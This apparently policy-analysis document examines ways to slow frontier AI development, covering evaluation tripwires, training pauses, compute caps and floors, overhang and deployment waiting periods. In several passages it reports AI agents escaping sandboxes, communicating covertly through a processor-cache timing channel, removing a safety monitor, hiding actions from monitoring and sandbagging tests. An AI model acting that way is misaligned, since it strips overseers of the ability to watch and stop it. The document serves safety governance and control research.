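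If a developer stopped training at every alarm, most of its stops would be for false alarms, and its managers would soon want to loosen the test. The usual answer is a two-stage line, in which a quick test gives a warning and a slower, more demanding test has to confirm the danger before the developer stops. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 40 of the 45 real alarms and 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 81% of the confirmed alarms are real.

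Adding the second test raises the number of dangerous models missed from 5 to about 10 out of 50. The tests' errors may also be correlated, since a model that deliberately underperforms on one will probably do so on the other. The developer should therefore make the first test as sensitive as practical and start some safeguards as soon as it gives a warning, without waiting for confirmation.

OpenAI followed this order with Astra. When early evaluations were inconclusive, it restricted work on the model and kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the problems in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra did well again, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, led by experts,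 it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Confirmation took 25 days, so the month allowed in the formula is about right for a company that already has the staff and the tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that applies the same design on a scale of minutes, monitoring models during training and evaluation. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

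A single detector with the error rates above would be too inaccurate for this job. If one action in 100,000 were a real violation, it would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response to an alarm is to test more. Testing gives the developer information but protects no one in the meantime, so it makes sense on its own only when the danger is still some way off.

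The next step is stronger safeguards, which may protect against thieves, malicious customers or the model itself while allowing work to continue. After July, OpenAI began running model-written code in stronger sandboxes (sealed-off software environments) and cutting risky work off from the internet. It says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so safeguards can act as a throttle even when that isn't their purpose.

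With slower scaling, the developer holds back its largest training runs while smaller ones continue. Researchers still get new models to study, and the next model can't be much stronger than the last. But small runs may not show how a model from a large run will behave.

A training pause temporarily stops some or all training. It prevents new abilities from appearing but doesn't remove those existing models already have. For example, if someone has already stolen a dangerous model, pausing work on its successor won't stop them from using the stolen one.

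Withdrawal is the most severe response. The developer takes a model away from customers, then from its own staff. In the extreme case, such as the Carnegie Endowment's example of a model too dangerous even to store, the developer deletes it. Holding a model back before release is milder because no customer relies on it yet.

Severity also depends on scope. A two-week pause in one kind of training may burden a company less than months of extra security work on everything it does, so a rule that requires only a "pause" leaves most of the decision open.

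### Who decides, and what makes a tripwire hard

For now, the companies decide where to set the line and what to do when it is crossed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The government had no formal part in the August slowdown. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

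Amodei wants to change this by law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. He proposes no values for them. He also has a tripwire for Anthropic that involves no measurement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A critic could never show that the company had crossed this line, because it depends only on what the company believes.

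A tripwire with an automatic response still isn't hard if the developer can quietly reinterpret the measurement. Companies have built something close to an automatic tripwire for single tasks. When a monitor flags possible unauthorised activity by Astra during a customer's task, the system stops the task automatically, although ChatGPT users may then review the action and let it continue. OpenAI warns customers that this sometimes stops legitimate work.

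The rule for OpenAI's own research is a little softer. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People still have to carry out the pause, and they could refuse. But under this rule they are expected to pause when they are unsure, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would let the work continue. The difference matters a great deal because evidence about a new model is nearly always incomplete.

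No comparable mechanism halts a whole training programme. The software that allocates a company's chips could block any run above a certain size until an outside examiner had approved the test results. No manager could have an override, and few companies would accept that for a test whose alarms are false two times in three. A two-stage line is a possible compromise, in which a warning would automatically tighten monitoring, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and only a confirmed result would automatically stop the run.

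Without such a mechanism, a commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its pledge to pause.

### What should lift a response

If a developer stops because its model is too capable, it has to base the condition for resuming on safeguards, because the model won't become less capable with time. Someone has to measure those safeguards separately from the capability that set off the tripwire.

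After an incident, the developer should find the cause, fix it, and then try hard to make the same thing happen again, which takes many tests. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it behaves in *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. With 1,200 agents, as in the July incident, a 3% rate would mean about 36 misbehaving. Getting the upper limit down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tests. Even then, a model that recognises the tests could pass them all.

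The team that wants to restart shouldn't be the only one to judge the evidence for restarting. A fixed end date is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a pause that ends after six weeks regardless gives nobody a reason to fix anything. A date for reviewing the evidence is more useful, since it also keeps a temporary limit from becoming permanent through neglect.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

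OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped some of their own work several times in the second half of 2026. The main measures were:

| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | From 7 August, with separate end dates for each piece of work | Moving the work to a more secure environment |
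| OpenAI's summer training pause | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger training environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | The same | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to break out, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown |
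| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards | Moving the model towards release | Still an example of a held-back model on 18 November | A safety review |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic wanted higher standards of security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on security |

Only the restrictions on Astra were clearly triggered by a threshold the company had set beforehand. Even then, the framework called for safeguards during development but left OpenAI to decide what to do until they were ready. OpenAI chose to pause the work that lacked them and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Classifying the model also took judgement. One of the two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human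 help, and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision that Astra was safe enough to release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has further layers of protection behind them. In a second test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether they would try to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

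That is a large improvement, but the calculation above shows the limits of a score of zero. The decoy test also covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so it gave little reason for confidence that the model would avoid others, such as removing a safety monitor, as an Astra agent did.

The summer training pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI also cited the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each piece of work separately before allowing it to resume. This seems a sensible response to an incident that nobody yet understands, because a narrower pause could easily miss the cause.

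Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it held back its largest runs. On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment from these smaller runs before going ahead with its largest one. Ten days later it went ahead, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place. It gave no figure in either announcement for how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted the run because the models had passed or because it had waited long enough.

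The September incident gives some reason to doubt that the new protections were complete. About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused again, this time stopping evaluation of its most capable models as well as training.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that the pause had ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. Some agents found a way to communicate through a processor's cache, by changing the data in it and timing how long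 the data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for secret cooperation between agents.

This test looked directly for the kind of failure that had caused the pause, which was much better than waiting for another accident. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors. An agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice only after it had got out.

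On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

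OpenAI replaced the pause with a lasting restriction. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, using a stored collection of web pages instead. The company will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't describe those improvements. The restriction could therefore last for years or end whenever the company finds it inconvenient.

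The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay came from judgements about whether the companies were ready. Such judgements let a company act before an incident hurts anyone, and on dangers that its written thresholds don't cover. But outsiders can't predict these decisions, or say afterwards that a company should have made one and didn't.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the clearest case. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The main aims were to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Acting before pretraining makes sense for both, because there is not yet a model that could be stolen or misbehave. According to UA.News'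 *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 people to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Six weeks is short compared with the margins worked out above. At 15 index points a year, it amounts to about 1.7 points of progress, roughly half the assumed elicitation gap. The real loss is probably smaller, since Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Six weeks can still be a real commercial sacrifice, and Amodei considers it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

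Some readers doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, but also reports that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share offering. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the company did postpone something.

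Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. This is better than a fixed end date because it ties the restart to the reason for the delay. Anthropic alone will decide whether the progress is good enough.

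## Slowing development by limiting compute

Anthropic's delay holds back one large training run while smaller experiments continue. A rule that limits compute could similarly cap only single runs, or it could cap all research. These caps would be very different, even if both were measured in FLOP, because developers use most of their research compute on experiments. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, puts the run that produces the finished model at about 10% of the total, although this figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year.

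Either kind of limit needs a trustworthy account of how a company uses its chips, which is why *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes audited accounts the first step.

### Caps on training and inference

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes two hard caps on compute in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. The first limits the total compute used to produce any AI model output, including both training and inference, to 10^27 FLOP. The second limits a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would also have to report these figures for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

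Aguirre estimates that the speed cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size would use up the whole 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. The speed cap matters because a trained model can do far more when its owner runs it faster or runs many copies together. Aguirre applies the cap to a whole system of connected models, so a developer could not get around it by dividing one task among copies.

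The caps don't apply to smaller models. When Aguirre proposed them in 2025, 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model, so they would have had little immediate downside. Checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the caps, and Aguirre concedes that within each country the system would look a lot like nationalising computation.

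Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence. He thinks they are unlikely to prevent AI that is merely powerful enough to cause serious disruption, unless governments set them quite low. He would address that danger with strict liability and licensing.

Like any fixed compute limit, these caps would have to come down as methods improve. Aguirre notes that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. Cheaper hardware would also give governments many more owners to watch. If the same performance costs 30% less each year, a cluster that costs $100 million today will cost about $12 million in six years.

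In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply that could stop any training run above a compute threshold. An expert panel would keep the threshold up to date, lowering it when a new model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. They don't want ability tests to trigger the pause directly, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Amodei, by contrast, prefers his capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI.

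A cap on single runs also does not restrict the other 90% of research compute. A developer could run thousands of experiments below the cap and use the resulting methods in its next permitted run. But some methods work only at scale. Calero doubts that anyone could have made reasoning work in a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran.

### Caps and taxes on research compute

Calero would cap the total compute that each company may use for research and development in a year, counting failed runs as well as successful ones. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each further block of research compute more expensive than the last, starting at a level that small companies never reach. Calero would also keep a cap on single training runs as a backstop, so that no company could put its whole allowance into one model. This cap would work immediately, whereas cutting experiments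 takes longer to slow the flow of new methods.

If harm jumps once a system passes some level of ability, as it might with a model that escapes control, a government needs certainty about the quantity of compute, which a cap provides. A tax is better suited to harm that rises smoothly, as with changes that society needs time to adapt to, because it lets the most valuable research continue and prices out the rest. But the most valuable research may also be the most dangerous, and a company close to automating its own research would probably pay almost any tax.

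A tax also becomes less effective as research becomes more profitable. Suppose a block of research compute costs $100 million and a company expects it to bring in $150 million. A 60% tax raises the cost to $160 million, so the company doesn't buy it. If better methods raise the expected return to $170 million the next year, the same tax no longer stops the purchase. Calero sees some benefit in this because it relieves the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap.

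A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress safely. This would give it a commercial reason to do safety research.

Research compute is harder to count than the compute for one large training run, because companies spread it over many jobs. Some of these jobs are hard to classify, such as generating training data or running a model for the finance department. A company might also split itself into several firms, each with its own cap, unless the law counted their compute together. A cap per company holds back only the leaders, which lets followers catch up.

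### Floors for customers and safety research

A compute floor limits capabilities research by reserving a minimum share of a developer's compute for other uses. AI Futures Project suggests requiring each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company still earns money from most of its chips, so the rule costs it much less than leaving them idle would.

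The forecasters require publication because they doubt that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. A company that disguised capability work as safety work would pay for all the compute and still have to share the results with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might not let safety researchers use its production code, which would make their work less relevant. The forecasters would therefore start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies misused all of it. They would allow exceptions for sensitive code and raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress.

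A developer could also get around the customer floor by selling compute to an outside company that uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. Or it could train on its records of customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would have developers agree to do neither.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer and milder proposal from the same group, would cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 and move the rest to other uses. The cap covers anything that makes models more capable, including data generation and any customer conversations the company trains on. In the paper's example, which uses a slightly looser limit, capability work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway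 phase of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

Both proposals limit capability research rather than service to customers. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers instead. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also makes customers wait longer for better services.

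In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cuts capability research. If Gan is right, a company could get most of the reduction in risk by doing more safety research, without slowing down at all. This conclusion depends on how well compute turns into safety, which is much harder to estimate than how well it turns into capability.

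### Sending every chip to customers

A customer floor of 100% amounts to a pause. Companies can sell the models they already have, but any chip that isn't serving a customer has to sit idle, so nobody can train a new frontier model. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a pause with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

The pause also takes compute away from safety researchers. The forecasters would like to exempt them if somebody can make that work, but an exemption would bring back the problem of telling safety research from capability research. During the pause, engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies could stockpile training data to use later.

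Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

### How much a cut slows research

A simple formula gives a sense of how much these rules would slow research:

research speed ∝ (research share × total compute)^½

The exponent of one half reflects diminishing returns. A company with four times the research compute progresses only twice as fast, since it has already run its most promising experiments and people still have to interpret the results. More capable models also speed up research, so the formula compares speeds at the same level of capability.

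If a company cuts its research share from 50% to 5%, it has a tenth of the research compute. The square root of a tenth is about 0.32, so the company keeps about 32% of its speed at a given capability. The true figure might be higher. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The company would then have an effective 10% and keep about 45% of its speed.

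The slowdown fades because 5% of a growing total also grows. If total compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. By then, 5% of the company's chips provides as much compute as 50% did at the start, so growth has cancelled the cut. To prevent this, a regulator would have to halve the share every six months, to 2.5%, then 1.25%. Calero's cap avoids the problem because it limits the amount of compute instead of the share, so it stays the same until someone raises it.

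The restricted company still ends up behind where it would have been. According to the formula, it takes about 25 months to reach the capability that an unrestricted company reaches in 12, a delay of 13 months. The delay keeps growing if the rule stays in place, but it never exceeds 20 months. For a cut from 66% to 15%, the maximum is about 13 months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, though the match may be a coincidence.

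The doubling time may be longer than six months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2 times a year in late 2025. At that rate, growth would take 35 months to cancel the cut, and the maximum delay would also be 35 months.

The exponent is an assumption too. These are the effects of the same tenfold cut with other exponents, again with total compute doubling every six months:

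| Exponent | Speed kept at a given capability | Time to reach what an unrestricted company reaches in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 20 months |
| 0.45 | 35% | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 25 months |
| 0.7 | 20% | 27 months |
| 1 | 10% | 30 months |

Growth cancels the cut after about 20 months in every row, because that depends only on the amount of research compute.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If the amount of labour stays the same, progress is proportional to roughly the square root of research compute. But AI labour also runs on chips, which the proposals above count as research compute. If AI did all the work, a tenfold cut in compute could reduce both factors tenfold, and progress would also fall tenfold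 because the exponents add up to 1. The same cap might therefore slow research more as companies automate it.

Tadepalli also uses the model to argue for limits on research compute. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute.

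A share cap cuts research compute once and then lets it grow again. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers what happens if compute grows more slowly. Compute and the length of tasks that models can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper derives from this that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task length. Results from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fit the theory, though that is limited evidence. If the theory holds, slower compute growth adds to the delay every year, whereas a one-time cut can cause only a limited delay.

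ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls less far behind than one might expect.

Another drawback of a fixed-share cap is that most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability, when a slowdown is worth less, as AI Futures Project concedes. This is one reason to add a waiting period before a new model may help with research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining the two, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect later.

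### Whether new methods need much compute

A limit on compute slows research only to the extent that researchers need the compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they have needed in the past. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate the total FLOP used in each set of experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design used in most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

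Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under each of two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a developer may run, for instance to 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the chips it may own and use, for instance to five H100s. The difference matters because nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Some of these were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model. ZeRO, a method for training a model across many chips, was one of the nine, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

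Even a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

The data probably understate the compute that research takes. Papers tend to leave out failed experiments, and later teams often use much more compute to confirm that a method works in a large model. Barnett also had no data on methods that closed laboratories do not publish, and he left out everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so the caps might have blocked even fewer innovations.

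Researchers are also using more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

Barnett's finding is compatible with the square-root formula. He asks whether a team could have made each discovery under a cap, while the formula describes how fast a company makes discoveries overall. Suppose a developer has the equivalent of a million H100s and may use 5% of them for research. Those 50,000 are 50 times what the median innovation would take in 2028, so the developer could test almost any single idea, but far fewer at once than without the cap. Barnett's finding is more of a problem for a treaty that aims to stop new methods everywhere,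 since a small group with a few hundred chips could still discover many of them.

### What piles up during a slowdown

While a limit is in force, some of the inputs to AI keep growing. Chips, data or ideas that pile up in this way form an overhang, which allows a jump when the limit ends. Each design leaves a different one:

| Design | What piles up | What a sudden release allows |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on training and inference | Chips, data and methods from smaller experiments | A far larger run that uses all the new methods at once |
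| Cap or tax on research compute | Chips, and ideas that nobody has had the compute to test | Many more experiments, followed by larger runs |
| Floors for customers and safety research | Chips serving customers, and any capability gains from published research | A rapid transfer of chips from customers to research |
| All compute to customers | Chips, stored training data and cheaper ways to run models | A return to training with more compute and data than before |

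If the rule ends after 20 months, the company that cut its research share to 5% will have ten times as much total compute as when the rule began. Returning the share to 50% will immediately multiply its research compute by ten, which by the square-root formula will speed up its research about 3.2 times. An unrestricted company would be just as fast by then, but it would already have more capable models. The restricted company will still have to pass through the later, more dangerous levels of capability, and it will do so with more compute, and therefore in less time, than if there had been no rule.

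Calero describes this problem using a "critical window", the range of capability in which preparation helps most. A six-month pause that ends shortly before the window can leave slightly less time inside it than no pause. A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because more actors can afford to exceed it and each gains more by doing so.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out a more extreme case, based on AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while chips continued to accumulate. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year without the added compute would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase,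 it would take less than a day. These figures imply that the explosion's speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.7. If the exponent were one half, the explosion in 2033 would take about five weeks, which is still very little time to react.

However, developers might not catch up completely after a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that leading systems attract more researchers to the field, which speeds up progress. A pause weakens this effect, so some of the lost progress may never be recovered. Calero notes that weaker demand could also slow hardware improvements over several years, because chipmakers learn by making chips. This slowdown in hardware would probably be smaller under a customer floor, since the chips would still earn money.

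AI Impacts also asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than a two-year pause followed by a sudden jump to the same level. For research that needs the most capable models, steady progress seems much better, because researchers can study each new model as it arrives. For passing laws or securing data centres, the pause might be nearly as useful.

### Gradual release and limits on chips

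Calero's main remedy is to raise the caps slowly rather than release them suddenly, starting before the critical window and continuing through it, so that developers use up some of the overhang. A government might also keep the caps until progress slows by itself, for example because communication delays between chips make larger runs impractical. The overhang would then disappear without a jump.

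A schedule for releasing compute to research can look gradual and still be fast. If research's share of total compute rises from 5% to 50% over two years, the share grows by about 10% a month. If total compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 12% a month. Research compute then grows by about 24% a month and doubles every 3.3 months. A regulator who wants slow growth should set the schedule in FLOP, not as a share of total compute.

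Limiting the number of chips would reduce the overhang at its source. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas for advanced chips among their controls, and a hardware cap like the one Barnett studied would limit how many each company could own. But customers and safety researchers would also lose compute. Calero opposes even a moratorium on new data centres, partly because it would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks restrictions on chip factories would do overwhelming collateral damage.

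For an international deal, AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side would lose its chips if the deal collapsed. The group considers this less important for limits within the United States alone, which it expects to delay development by a year or so at most. But total compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in just one year, enough to double the speed of research according to the square-root formula.

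## Slowing development by limiting AI's part in AI research

A cap on research compute still lets a company use its newest model for whatever research the cap allows. Several proposals instead restrict how the company uses that model. The company may train, test and usually sell it, but must wait before using it to build the next one.

### The loop and where a waiting period cuts it

Researchers at a frontier developer propose a change, write the code for it, run an experiment and decide from the result what to try next. A better model does more of this work, or does it faster, so the company finds improvements sooner. The company uses those improvements to train a still better model, which then does the same work. Unless something else limits it, research speeds up with every new model.

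The speed-up depends on staff using each finished model in their research, and a waiting period delays that step. Suppose a developer finishes model B on 1 March under a 90-day rule. Until 30 May, its researchers have to rely on the older model A while they design and build model C. They can still study B and test it for weaknesses, and customers may already be using it.

In the essay that proposes such a rule, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum (quoted at length in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end are mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which Anthropic has used models for years. At the other is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company allowing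 it would be acting dangerously. A waiting period permits all the uses in between, whether safe or dangerous, once the model is old enough.

### From 14 days to a ban

Amodei proposed the waiting period on 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for legislation, and promised a shorter one at Anthropic in the meantime. AI Futures Project had suggested a nine-month wait that summer. annawang (2026) proposed a third design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The table compares these three designs with two stricter rules, a fixed capability cap and a ban.

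| Version | Models that may help with AI research | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise | All except a new frontier model in its first 14 days | Alignment, safety and security work |
| Amodei's proposal for law | All except a significantly more capable model in its first 60 to 90 days | Narrow ones for safety work |
| annawang's design | Those registered with an auditor at least 10 days earlier, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing and emergencies |
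| AI Futures Project's waiting period | Those that finished training at least nine months earlier | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Fixed capability cap | Those below a set score | Depends on the rule |
| Ban | None | Depends on the rule |

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

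A waiting period acts as a capability cap that rises automatically, because every model eventually becomes old enough to use in AI research. Unless somebody raises it, a fixed cap becomes stricter as the best models improve. AI Futures Project mentions a cap based on the Epoch Capabilities Index but considers it more complicated than a waiting period. Someone would have to score every model, whereas a date is easy to check. The group describes a complete ban on AI in AI research as the extreme case and thinks a nine-month wait would be more sustainable.

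### How much research a delay costs

Research productivity here means the progress that a company's staff make per month with a given amount of compute. Suppose it rises tenfold over an 18-month takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities climb quickly. (AI Futures Project uses the same 18 months in an example, as the time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed.) If the rise is steady, a simple formula gives the share of productivity that remains when researchers must use older models:

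share left = 10^(−lag in months / 18)

A nine-month lag is half the length of the takeoff, so researchers work with models that are behind by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). This leaves them with 32% of the productivity they would otherwise have had.

This is a first approximation, because it takes the distance between old and new models from a takeoff without the rule. The lag itself slows progress, so nine months later the newest model is not as far ahead as the formula assumes. If the lag leaves a share *s* of research speed, models advance only *s* times as fast, and the gap shrinks to match:

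*s* = 10^(−*s* × lag in months / 18)

For nine months, the solution is about 0.54. The table gives both estimates and the length of the whole takeoff under the corrected one.

| Lag | Share left, first approximation | Share left, corrected | Length of an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 94% | 95% | 19 months |
| 60 days | 78% | 81% | 22 months |
| 3 months | 68% | 75% | 24 months |
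| 9 months | 32% | 54% | 33 months |

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait before staff can use a new model hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a takeoff would involve six more generations of Claude, which makes 84 days of waiting. But research continues during each wait, with staff using the previous model. If each generation multiplies productivity by about 1.47 (tenfold over six generations), staff work at 68% of full speed during a wait and lose about four and a half days of progress, or 27 days over all six generations.

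More detailed modelling gives similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, almost exactly the four months in the table. They explain that the effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

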